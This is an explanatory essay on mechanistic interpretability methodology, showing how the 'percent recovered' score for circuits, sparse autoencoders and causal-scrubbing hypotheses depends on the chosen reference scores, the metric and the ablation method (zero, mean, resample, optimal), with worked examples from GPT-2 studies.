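# Choosing denominators for how much behaviour an explanation recovers

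## The fraction behind "percent recovered"

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by studying which of its internal parts take part in a behaviour and what each part computes. Its explanations are nearly always incomplete, so researchers report how much of the behaviour an explanation accounts for, often as a percentage. They might say, for example, that it "recovers" 87% of the model's performance. That percentage is a fraction whose numerator depends on how well the explanation does in an experiment. The denominator is the distance between two reference scores, which the researcher chooses to count as 0% and 100%. Changing either reference score can change the percentage by more than improving the explanation would.

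### Explanations and how researchers score them

Most of this work concerns language models, networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability to every possible next token. A typical language model has layers of attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and MLPs, small sub-networks that process each position separately. The numbers these components pass on are the model's activations.

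An explanation may be a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that is thought to carry out one task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses the most studied circuit in any language model as its main example. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described this circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The circuit's task is to continue sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name that occurs only once, Mary.

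Other explanations rewrite an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, each of which researchers hope has a meaning people can understand. This sum is the SAE's reconstruction, and it always has some error.

An explanation can also be a hypothesis about what particular components compute. *Causal Scrubbing*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expresses such a hypothesis formally as a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph that a human can read, and a mapping between the two. In its toy example, one component checks whether the first number in the input exceeds 3, another checks the second number, and a third outputs whether either check succeeded. Under the hypothesis, anything the mapping leaves out is irrelevant to the behaviour.

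All of these face the same kind of test, which Redwood Research sums up as "ablate, then measure". The researcher runs the model with the explanation in place, disturbs everything that the explanation treats as unimportant, and looks at how well the model still performs. For a circuit C in a model M, Miller and colleagues write the disturbed model as

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)), for every activation a outside C,

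which means: feed in the input x as usual, but overwrite each activation a that does not belong to the circuit with a replacement value ã. With an SAE, the researcher puts the reconstruction where the activation was, so that the error term drops out. With a hypothesis, the researcher swaps activations between inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference.

The component's output has to be overwritten with some value because later components take it as input. Three methods are in common use. Zero ablation writes zeros, mean ablation writes the component's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation writes its activation on a different input. That input is either drawn at random or a "corrupted" prompt built to resemble the original, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Miller and colleagues point out that mean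 and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the dataset. For example, these methods remove the information about which name occurred twice but preserve the fact that the text is an English sentence about people and a store. Researchers disagree about which of the three methods is the fairest test.

### Three ways to measure performance

The score for the disturbed model is its cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of 13.5% has a loss of 2 nats on that token. At 5% the loss is 3 nats, and at about one in 440,000 it is 13 nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so a loss of 13 is worse than uniform guessing. A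 model reaches it only by confidently predicting wrong tokens.

Logit difference suits tasks with one right answer and one plausible wrong one. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The metric subtracts the wrong answer's logit (John) from the right answer's (Mary), so higher is better. The result equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.55 for GPT-2 on the name task, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

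KL divergence compares the whole output of the disturbed model with the whole output of the intact one. If P is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and Q the disturbed model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln [P(t) / Q(t)],

summed over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) scores circuits this way at the last position of the prompt. The correct answer plays no part in the formula, so a circuit that corrects one of the model's mistakes pays for the correction just as it would for a new mistake. Average loss behaves quite differently. A disturbed model that does better than the original on half of the prompts and equally worse on the other half has the same average loss as the original, while its KL divergence may be large.

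### The recovered share

Call the score that counts as 0% the lower reference, L, and the score that counts as 100% the upper reference, U. The upper reference is usually the intact model's score; the lower one is often the score of a model with all the relevant parts ablated. If E is the score with the explanation in place, then

recovered share = (E − L) / (U − L).

The distance between L and U is the denominator. Subtracting the share from one gives the remainder, the part that the explanation fails to recover:

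1 − (E − L) / (U − L) = (U − E) / (U − L).

The absolute gap is the distance between U and E, measured in the metric's own units. As long as the explanation does no better than the intact model, the remainder is this gap divided by the denominator, so the lower reference affects the remainder only through the denominator.

This fraction has several names in the literature. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise logit differences so that the run on the corrupted prompt scores 0 and full restoration scores 1, but for KL divergence they report the difference without dividing it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls the fraction "faithfulness" and sets zero at the empty circuit, with every component mean-ablated. For SAEs, it is called "loss recovered". *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated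 Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes it as one minus the unrecovered fraction, with zero ablation as the lower reference.

Sometimes a paper uses a lower reference without stating it. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that its circuit's average logit difference lies 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, "or only 13%". Dividing by 3.56 implicitly sets L at a logit difference of zero, where the two names are equally likely, so the circuit recovers 87%. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* obtained a logit difference of −3.55 by giving every attention head its activation from a corrupted prompt. With L at that value, the same gap would be 6.5% of the denominator and the circuit would recover about 93%.

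Suppose an intact model has a loss of 2 nats, which rises to 3 nats with the explanation in place and to 13 nats when all the relevant activations are ablated. The recovered share is (3 − 13) / (2 − 13) = 10/11, or 91%. The unrecovered share is 1/11, or 9%, and the absolute gap between the intact model's loss and the loss with the explanation in place is 1 nat.

Suppose a colleague prefers a gentler ablation for the lower reference, and it yields a loss of 7 nats rather than 13. The share becomes 4/5, or 80%. With a lower reference of 3.5 nats, it becomes 0.5/1.5, or 33%. The explanation is the same in each case, and the disturbed model's loss is still 3 nats, 1 nat above the intact model's. Only the denominator has changed, from 11 nats to 5 to 1.5. Reporting 95% with this explanation would require a lower reference 20 nats above the intact model's loss.

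Converting between a gap and a percentage therefore requires knowing the denominator. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports only gaps. Putting standard SAE reconstructions into nine language models raised the loss by between 0.08 nats (GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B) and 0.24 nats (Pythia-6.9B). The 0.24-nat gap would be 98% recovered with a denominator of 11 nats, but 84% with a denominator of 1.5 nats.

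### Changing the units

Converting losses from nats to bits means dividing every value by ln 2, or 0.693. The example's 13, 3 and 2 nats become 18.8, 4.3 and 2.9 bits. The gap grows from 1 nat to 1.44 bits, but the share is still 91%. Any linear change of units leaves the share unchanged. If each score m becomes αm + β, with α not zero, β cancels in both subtractions and α cancels in the division. Since α can be negative, the share is also the same whether the researcher uses loss, where lower is better, or log-probability, where higher is better.

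Nonlinear changes to the metric, however, can change the recovered share. Perplexity, a common measure of language-model performance, is e raised to the power of the loss. In the first case, the three scores become roughly 442,413, 20.1 and 7.4, and the recovered share rises to 99.997%. One could equally convert each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens, which is e to the power of minus the loss. The intact model then scores 13.5%, the explanation 5.0% and the ablated model almost 0%, and the share drops to 37%.

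| Lower reference (nats) | Denominator (nats) | Absolute gap (nats) | Share, loss in nats or bits | Share, perplexity | Share, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11 | 1 | 91% | 99.997% | 37% |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 98.8% | 36% |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 33% | 51% | 19% |

The shift would go in the same direction with other numbers. Perplexity stretches the bad end of the scale, so the ablated model's score dominates the denominator, and any explanation that scores between the two references appears to recover more than it does in nats. Probability stretches the good end, so every such explanation appears to recover less.

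Logit differences and probabilities are related in a similar way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component that adds 2 to an answer's logit may raise that answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They favour logit difference partly because components add their outputs together inside the network, and a fixed addition there changes the logits by a roughly fixed amount. This is a reason to compute the share from logit differences, but it does not make shares computed on the two scales comparable.

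### Shares above 100% and below zero

The formula has the same form as R-squared in statistics, where predicting the average for every case scores 0% and perfect prediction scores 100%. Weather forecasters' skill scores also take this form, usually with the long-run average for the date as the forecast that scores 0%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, measures the "unexplained variance" of a reconstructed activation as, in effect, one minus an R-squared.

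A circuit can score higher than the intact model, however, whereas nothing can score higher than perfect prediction. On the name task, *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* found a circuit with a logit difference of 3.62, and an earlier circuit from 2022 reached 4.11, against 3.55 for the whole of GPT-2. With the corrupted model's −3.55 as the lower reference, these come to 101% and 108%. A circuit can outscore the whole model by omitting attention heads that work against the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an unsolved problem, since a circuit with only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may appear to recover everything. KL divergence prevents a circuit from outscoring the intact model, because no output can be closer to the intact model's than an identical one. But Heimersheim and Nanda add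 that it also tracks much variation that the researcher may not care about.

A negative share means that the explanation scored worse than the lower reference. In the running example, this happens whenever the lower reference is below 3 nats. The share is −100% at 2.5 nats and −900% at 2.1 nats. The gap between the explanation and the upper reference is 1 nat in both cases, but at 2.1 nats the denominator is only 0.1 nats, which makes the percentage much larger. Barez and colleagues warn that denominators close to zero can produce such values in practice, and suggest a version of the score that stays between 0 and 1.

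The denominator can also be negative. When the intact model gets a prompt wrong, its logit difference may be lower than the corrupted run's, and then a change that makes the answer even worse raises the share recovered. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, avoids this by taking the absolute value of the denominator, but the intact model then scores −1 instead of 1 on such prompts.

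The appendix to Redwood Research's *Causal scrubbing* defines 0% as the loss that results from shuffling the correct labels among the model's outputs. This loss is higher than that of a well-calibrated guess made with no information. The appendix describes the resulting percentage as "not very meaningful as a fraction" and as an "arithmetic aid" for comparing losses, but maintains that a hypothesis closer to 100% makes predictions more consistent with the model.

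## Stating the claim and the quantity to be recovered

The statement "the explanation recovers 80% of the behaviour" is incomplete until the researcher specifies what the 80% is a share of. The share is measured between two reference scores. The lower should be the score expected if the explanation contributed nothing, and the upper should be the score expected if it left nothing out. Both depend on what the researcher is claiming, so writing the claim out in full before running the experiment settles most of the denominator. A researcher who chooses the denominator afterwards can pick whichever version gives the best percentage.

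The claim also has to name a quantity and a set of inputs. *Causal scrubbing* treats every behaviour as the average value of some function over a specified distribution of inputs. For the name task, this is the average loss on a set of synthetic sentences. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence: if A was followed by B earlier, they predict B after the next A. For these heads, the quantity is the loss on only those tokens that follow the rule. The function need not be a loss. In one image-recognition network, researchers explained the correlation between a neuron's activation and whether a curve in the picture was close to a particular angle. The method does not separate the model from the metric, so a researcher who changes the metric is explaining a different behaviour.

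### Five claims and the references they need

| Claim about the explanation | Lower reference (0%) | Upper reference (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| It accounts for the model's performance over knowing nothing | Score when outputs have no relation to inputs, for example with shuffled labels | Intact model |
| It accounts for the model's performance beyond a simple heuristic | The heuristic's score on the same data | Intact model |
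| It accounts for one component's contribution | Score of the model with only that component ablated | Intact model |
| It accounts for the difference between two matched prompts | Model's score on the corrupted prompt | Model's score on the original prompt |
| It beats a rival explanation | Score with the rival explanation in place | Intact model |

Redwood Research uses shuffled labels because it aims to explain why the model makes its particular guesses. Someone with no idea how the model works could still propose that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and the shuffled-label loss is the loss we would expect if that were true.

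A claim about performance beyond a heuristic is usually harder to support. In the earlier example, the intact model has a loss of 2 nats and the explanation a loss of 3. Suppose a rule that predicts each word from the previous word alone has a loss of 5 nats. The explanation then recovers 67% of the model's advantage over the rule, and 91% of its advantage over a lower reference of 13 nats. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell how much of the 91% the rule would have achieved by itself.

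To test a claim about one component, the researcher disturbs that component and lets the rest of the model run as usual, so the denominator is often very small. Redwood Research's experiment on induction heads also concerns particular components.

A claim about matched prompts leaves out what the two prompts share. On the name task, GPT-2 has a logit difference of 3.55 and its corrupted version has one of −3.55. The denominator is therefore 7.1, which measures the whole change from favouring the wrong name to favouring the right one. A circuit that left the model undecided between the names would have a logit difference of zero and would recover 50%. If the claim were instead that the circuit explains why the model prefers the right name rather than having no preference, the same circuit would recover nothing.

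When the lower reference is a rival explanation, 0% means that the explanation and its rival have the same loss. If the rival's loss were 4 nats, the explanation in the example would recover 50% of what the rival missed. If it were 2.8 nats, the share would be −25%. The denominator shrinks as the rival improves, so these percentages are unstable when both explanations are good.

### Recovering performance or recovering outputs

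With the references settled, the researcher still has to decide whether the explanation should reproduce the model's overall performance or its individual outputs. Expected loss, the average loss over the dataset, measures performance. KL divergence from the intact model measures how closely the outputs match, as does a count of how often the disturbed model gives the same answer as the intact one, including the same wrong answers. Performance and agreement can differ considerably. If the intact and disturbed models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, the explanation has recovered all of the model's accuracy, but if they have no failed question in common, they agree on only 60.

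*Causal scrubbing* prefers expected loss to matching outputs, because an explanation that has to match the outputs also has to account for any noise that drives part of the model's behaviour. An extreme case is an untrained network with random weights. Its outputs vary from one input to the next, and matching them would require explaining all this variation even though the network is doing "nothing interesting". Shuffling the labels leaves this network's loss roughly unchanged, so with expected loss the denominator is close to zero and there is nothing to explain.

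The same appendix has a less extreme case, a toy model that stores two independent variables in a single neuron. Whenever the model uses one variable, some of the other leaks in as an error. A reasonable explanation is that the model represents both variables and does not compensate for the leakage. Causal scrubbing tests this by keeping the part that carries the signal and taking the error from another, randomly chosen input. The swap changes individual outputs but leaves the expected loss about the same, because the errors have about the same effect on average. If the model had been compensating for the leakage, the swap would have disrupted the compensation and changed the loss. An explanation that seems to be correct therefore scores well on expected loss but would score worse on output matching.

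Even here, the metric can be misleading. If the hypothesis splits the error into two parts and samples each from a different input, the parts partly cancel. When the two parts are identical, this halves the variance of the error, so the disturbed model looks better than the real one.

In *All of eca's Comments + Replies*, eca, a reader of the proposal, objected that the average loss can hide large changes in the function a network computes. In eca's example, a large network trained on data that almost all follow y = sin x learns to approximate that function well. A researcher then measures the loss on an unusual subset of the data where y is always 0, and finds a hypothesis that recovers 100% of the performance. But when plotted, the disturbed model's output looks like cos x. Over a full cycle, sin x and cos x have the same average squared distance from zero, 0.5, so the loss is the same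 for both.

The percentage defined in *Causal scrubbing* would be undefined for these labels, because they are identical, so shuffling them changes nothing and the denominator is zero. Labels that follow y = sin x + cos x give a nonzero denominator and keep the point of the example. The table gives averages over a full cycle.

| Output | Squared error against the labels | Squared distance from the intact model |
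|---|---|---|
| sin x (intact model) | 0.5 | 0 |
| cos x (with the explanation) | 0.5 | 1 |
| sin x, shuffled among the inputs (lower reference) | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Share recovered by cos x** | **100%** | **0%** |

The explanation recovers all of the model's performance but none of its outputs, because it matches those outputs no better than giving each input the model's answer to a different, random input would.

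LawrenceC, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that researchers are free to choose the metric and should choose one that expresses their question. A researcher who wants to explain why the network approximates sin x can measure the distance between its output and sin x. A researcher who uses squared error against the labels is asking why the network does as well or as badly as it does on that data, and cos x does exactly as badly. eca answered that a researcher usually doesn't know beforehand that the network computes sin x, and so couldn't choose that metric. eca thought it would be safer to prefer hypotheses that give both a low loss and outputs close to the original.

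According to a further reply in the discussion of *Causal scrubbing*, closely matching the original outputs would not be enough either. A network might compute sin x + sin x − sin x, with two components that produce the behaviour and one that inhibits it. A circuit with a single sin x component would match the outputs perfectly but miss two of the three components. According to the same reply, output matching would let through fewer false hypotheses, but loss is meaningful in itself, while a distance from the original outputs is rarely what anyone cares about.

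Another example in the appendix counts against relying on the expected score alone. A model sees a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, which it cannot compute. A correct guess earns 2 points in easy rounds and 10 in hard ones, while a wrong guess loses 1 point in easy rounds and 20 in hard ones. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The best policy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points. The hypothesis being tested, which is false, is that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Causal scrubbing replaces each input with another that should produce the same answer if the hypothesis is true. In hard rounds, half of these replacements are easy rounds in which the model guessed correctly. This raises the average score to about 2.6 points, ten times the model's actual average. Comparing outputs would expose the error, because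 the model always declines in hard rounds and the scrubbed version answers half of them.

The argument from noise is convincing when the claim is about why a model performs as it does on one dataset. It is weaker when the researcher hopes to predict the model's behaviour elsewhere, because a part with no net effect on these inputs may matter a lot on others. The choice of measure matters less for a model that is almost always right and confident, since any disturbed model with an equally low loss must give nearly the same outputs. Models of ordinary text are never that accurate and confident, so both measures are worth reporting for them. The discussion of *Causal scrubbing* ended with similar advice: a circuit that does well on one metric and badly on all the others has probably been fitted to that metric.

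### A claim about one attention head

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7). Their main result is that they can explain 76.9% of the head's impact. They argue that the head mainly stops the model from repeating words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it is already in the text. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", leaving more probability for "war".

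Several of the paper's other percentages measure different things. To see what the head does in practice, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of completions on which it had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. Copy suppression described 80% of this sample. From the head's weights alone, they also found that, for 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. These figures count examples and vocabulary entries and support the account of what the head does, but they have no lower or upper reference and are not recovered shares.

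The 76.9% comes from an ablation that removes everything from the head except copy suppression. The head's output at any position is a sum of contributions, one for each token that it can attend to. The researchers kept the contributions of only the 5% of those tokens that the model, at that stage of its computation, considered most likely to come next, and replaced the others with their averages. Within each contribution they kept, they preserved only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. They then measured the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and those of the model with the reduced head, averaged over OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Finally, they compared it with the divergence that results from mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output:

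effect explained = 1 − (average KL with only copy suppression preserved) / (average KL with the head's direct effect mean-ablated).

This is the recovered share with an upper reference of zero, the intact model's divergence from itself. The lower reference is the average divergence under mean ablation, which is also the denominator because the upper reference is zero. The full claim is that preserving only copy suppression avoids 76.9% of the KL divergence that mean-ablating the head's direct effect would cause on OpenWebText.

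McDougall and colleagues also applied each half of the ablation separately. Restricting what the head writes recovered 81.1%, and restricting which tokens it draws on recovered 95.2%. The first restriction therefore loses 18.9 percentage points and the second loses 4.8. Their sum, 23.7, is slightly more than the 23.1 points that the full ablation loses.

The second restriction reduces recovery only slightly, partly because it is lenient. For the tokens it keeps, the head's attention stays as strong as it was in the intact model, so the explanation does not have to predict that strength. The paper acknowledges that it does not explain precisely when, or how much, copy suppression is active. In a more demanding test, the researchers left what the head writes unchanged and recalculated its attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each token in the text. This recovered 25% of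 the KL divergence. Recovery rose to 61% after they included related words, such as plurals, and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary.

The main result depends heavily on whether the quantity to be recovered is performance or outputs. McDougall and colleagues describe the change in loss as a measure of how useful the head is, and KL divergence as a measure of how much it affects the output, whether it helps or harms. The same ablation recovers 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but 45% when measured by the average absolute change. The head harms almost as many completions as it helps, so most of its effect cancels out in the first average and none does in the second.

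KL divergence also gives little weight to changes in unlikely tokens. If an ablation raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1% to 0.2%, taking the difference proportionally from the other tokens, the loss falls by 0.69 nats but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. The paper gives such cases as a reason its results look worse on loss. The reduced head cannot reproduce these effects because it acts only on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The explanation does better where the head matters more, recovering 88.1% of the KL divergence in the 1% of completions on which mean ablation is most destructive.

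These results make it hard to accept the paper's central claim as stated, that "at least 76.9%" of the head's role is copy suppression. The figure is a good estimate for one metric, and 45% is a defensible answer to a slightly different question. L10H7 scored highest, but many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% under the same kinds of ablation. Some of the 76.9% may therefore reflect how much of any late head's output the ablation leaves in place, so the result needs to be compared with simple alternatives.

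The percentage also doesn't measure how much of GPT-2 Small the researchers have explained, because the denominator covers only one head's direct effect on the output. The head also affects the output by changing what later components do, although the direct path accounts for most of its effect on the loss. McDougall and colleagues' chart of the loss after removing these paths runs from 3.03 to 3.044 nats, a range of 0.014. A footnote suggests a larger effect, more than 0.05 nats, but both figures are small compared with the roughly 7.8 nats by which the model beats a uniform guess over its vocabulary.

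If that uniform guess were the lower reference, a model without the head would still recover about 99.8% of the intact model's performance on the chart's scale. An explanation that left out the head entirely would therefore score almost perfectly. This is why the denominator for a claim about a component needs to be that component's own contribution, even though the resulting percentage is less impressive.

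### What counts as 100%

Every claim in the table uses the model's own score as its upper reference. This choice is automatic when the metric compares outputs, because the intact model's distance from itself is zero. It is also automatic in practice for logit difference, which has no maximum and therefore no perfect score. With loss or accuracy, a researcher could instead use a perfect score or the best score that the data allow.

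The last two differ because data are often noisy. Nobody can predict a fair coin with an average loss below 0.69 nats, however good their model. In general,

expected loss = entropy of the data + KL(data‖model),

where the entropy is the part of the loss that even someone who knew the true probabilities would incur. Only the second term measures a shortcoming of the model. Neuroscientists face a similar limit when they test models against noisy recordings, and call it the noise ceiling.

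Suppose that the data in the running example have an entropy of 1.5 nats, and keep the lower reference at 13 nats.

| Upper reference | Loss (nats) | Explanation's share | Intact model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2 | 91% | 100% |
| Best score the data allow | 1.5 | 87% | 96% |
| Perfect score | 0 | 77% | 85% |

In each row, the explanation's share is 91% of the intact model's share. When the upper reference is better than the model, the explanation's share is therefore the product of how much of the model's performance the explanation recovers and how close the model comes to the ideal. A faithful explanation of a poor model would get a low percentage because the model is poor. Raising the upper reference also lowers the shares more steeply when the denominator is small. With a lower reference of 3.5 nats, the explanation recovers 33% measured against the intact model, 25%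 against the best score the data allow and 14% against a perfect score.

The intact model is therefore the right upper reference for a claim about how a model works. The best score the data allow suits a claim that the explanation captures the structure of the task. For instance, a researcher might want to know how much of the task a hand-written algorithm based on a circuit solves. The entropy, which sets this best score, is easy to calculate for synthetic data whose probabilities the researcher chose. For ordinary text it is unknown, and even the best available model's loss on fresh text gives only a probable upper bound. A perfect score is an appropriate reference only where the input fully determines the answer, as in arithmetic, because the best score the data allow is then perfect.

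## Choosing what counts as zero percent

Most researchers use the intact model as the upper reference, but they can choose from many lower references. Each defines differently what it means for an explanation to contribute nothing, and each leaves some knowledge in place. A model with one attention head set to zero still has all its other heads, and a rule that always gives the same answer is usually right if that answer is common. An explanation gets no credit for anything the lower reference already achieves.

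| Lower reference | Knowledge left in place | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Whatever the rest of the model can work out alone | The component's whole output matters, including any constant part |
| Mean ablation | The same, plus the component's average output | The way the component's output varies between inputs matters |
| Resample ablation | The same range of outputs as before, but attached to the wrong inputs | The model relies on the component's output matching the input |
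| Optimal ablation | The rest of the model, plus the most helpful constant output | The information that the component carries about the input matters |
| Shuffled outputs | The model's usual mix of answers and its confidence in them | The explanation accounts for which answer the model gives to which input |
| Constant predictor | How common each answer is | The explanation tells inputs apart |
| Word-frequency predictor | How common each word is | The explanation accounts for some use of context |
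| Word-pair predictor | How often each word follows the previous one | The explanation accounts for use of context beyond the previous word |

The dataset and implementation details also affect what an ablation leaves in place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, calculated each component's mean separately for every position in the prompt. Their prompts for the name task vary in length, so the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would have come from that prompt alone and identified it. To avoid this, they pooled the later positions. They also left the padding token at the start of each prompt intact. Its activations never vary, so they carry no information about the input, but attention heads may attend to that position when nothing else in the text is relevant.

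Resample ablation is especially sensitive to the dataset. In another of Li and Janson's tasks, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. All the prompts follow one template, so a randomly chosen replacement differs only in the noun and the years. Prompts for the name task follow several templates, so a replacement may differ at nearly every position, and resample ablation did more damage on that task as a result. Adding templates to a dataset can therefore worsen the performance that counts as zero percent, even though the model and the behaviour stay the same.

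Corrupted prompts avoid this problem by keeping most of the original words, but some behaviours have no suitable pair of prompts. Li and Janson's example is "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts each later word by one position, so the activation for "city" would replace the one for "in".

### The case against zero and mean ablation

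*Causal scrubbing* argues for resample ablation over zero and mean ablation, and gives three objections to the latter two. One is that they can give the rest of the model an activation unlike any it received in training. If a component's activations formed a ring, for example, their mean would fall in the empty middle. Training does not constrain how the model handles such a value, so the ablated model may perform better or worse than it should.

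Another objection to mean ablation is that its effect on measured performance can be arbitrary. Suppose a model predicts a number and happens to give larger answers when a component that is irrelevant to the data under study is set to its mean. Mean ablation then makes the guesses worse on a subset where the model usually guesses too high, so the component looks useful, but improves them on a subset where the model usually guesses too low. A researcher who used the ablated model as the lower reference would get a positive denominator on the first subset and a negative one on the second, although it should be zero on both.

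The remaining objection to zero and mean ablation is that a model may depend on the variation they remove. In Redwood Research's example, a model with three modules is trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The model normally uses modules 1 and 2, but when dropout switches off module 2, module 3 takes over and does almost as well. If module 2's mean output is zero, zero and mean ablation both have the same effect as dropout, so module 3 takes over, the score barely changes, and module 2 seems not to matter. Resample ablation instead replaces module 2's output with a plausible but wrong one, so the score drops.

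Language models compensate for missing components, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that self-repair can make an ablation underestimate a component's importance. That would make the denominator of a recovered share too small. The paper also treats zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of one intervention. With zero and mean ablation, the dose varies from prompt to prompt even when the replacement value is fixed.

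### What can be said for them

These objections concern using zero and mean ablation to test whether a component is unimportant. A lower reference is instead meant to estimate what the score would be if the component contributed nothing. Resample ablation is not obviously better for this, because an activation from another input contributes false information.

Zero ablation is also easy to reproduce, since it needs no dataset and no random draws. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which damages a model's weights rather than its activations, chose zero as "the most transparent fixed replacement rule". In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so a component that outputs zero adds nothing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) zero-ablates attention heads as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when they are completely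 off. It treats a large effect as evidence that the model needs the heads, but not as an accurate estimate of what they do.

Zeroing most of a model's components does not always wreck its output. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, kept eight small components at one position of a GPT-2-sized model and zeroed all the others there, and the model still produced the same next token. Keeping eight randomly chosen components instead never preserved the token in 115 predictions. On this evidence, zero is not a neutral value, but a model's remaining components can sometimes produce the same output even when a great many others are zeroed.

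The main argument against zero ablation is that a component may output much the same thing on every input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head always adds 100 to the residual stream. Zeroing this head could ruin the model's performance even though the head carries no information about the input. Mean ablation would leave the constant in place and do no damage. Mean-ablating the first-layer heads of the paper's own model, which continues sequences of numbers, raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The error doubled, but the paper describes the two values as very close and concludes that the heads' outputs hardly depend on the input. Whether the increase is small depends on the denominator, which could be, for instance, the error of a model that ignores its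 input.

Li and Janson identify when each method is the right choice. Zero ablation suits a model trained with dropout, because later components have learned to treat zero as missing information. However, dropout also encourages redundancy, which makes the model harder to divide into parts with distinct functions. Mean ablation is the best constant replacement when everything after the component is linear and the metric is squared error. In a transformer, most of the computation after a component is far from linear, so the mean may be a poor choice.

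The choice of ablation method sometimes matters little. In a vision transformer, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) found no significant difference between zero and mean ablation, and only slightly worse performance with resampling. More often, changing the method changes the size of the effects but not the ranking of components. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested its recall of facts. The first layer's MLP ranked first whether the researchers zeroed activations, averaged them or swapped them between prompts, but the paper notes that the size of its main effect depends on the method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) similarly reports a stable ranking of attention heads under zero, mean, resample and random-noise replacement. A stable ranking helps researchers find the important components, but it is less useful for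 calculating a recovered share, because the denominator is the size of an effect.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's alternative starts from a question: how well could the model have done without this component? They keep the rest of the model as it is and replace the component's activation A with a single constant for all inputs. The constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of KL(M(x) ‖ M(x | do(A = a))),

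where M(x) is the intact model's output on input x. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent, the method used to train the model itself.

One view is that an ablation can do damage in two ways. "Deletion" removes information that the model needs, and "spoofing" inserts information that is false or that conflicts with the output of other components. On this view, only the damage from deletion measures what the component contributes.

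In the simplest example, a model has to tell two inputs apart, is always certain of the right answer, and relies on one component to do it. If the component's information were removed and the model responded sensibly, it would give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component instead received its activation from the other input, the model would be certain of the wrong answer and its loss would be infinite. In both cases the component provides no correct information about the input, but the denominator is 0.69 nats in one and infinite in the other. Any explanation with a finite loss, however poor, would recover 100% against the infinite reference.

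Optimal ablation minimises spoofing by using a*, the constant replacement value that gives the lowest expected loss. It always does at least as well as any other ablation whose replacement is independent of the input. Zero and mean ablation each use a constant, so their loss cannot be lower than that of a*. Resample ablation draws values at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses those values would give as constants, and this average cannot be lower than the loss of a* either. The guarantee holds for the metric and dataset used to choose a*. It does not cover corrupted prompts, since each of these depends on the original prompt and may preserve useful information about it.

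Li and Janson compared the methods on the name task by separately ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. They conclude that spoofing causes most of the damage that the other methods measure. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components also best matched the ranking from corrupted prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

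Optimal ablation did less damage than the other methods when ablating everything outside a circuit. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections kept, the best circuits under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best under corrupted prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation.

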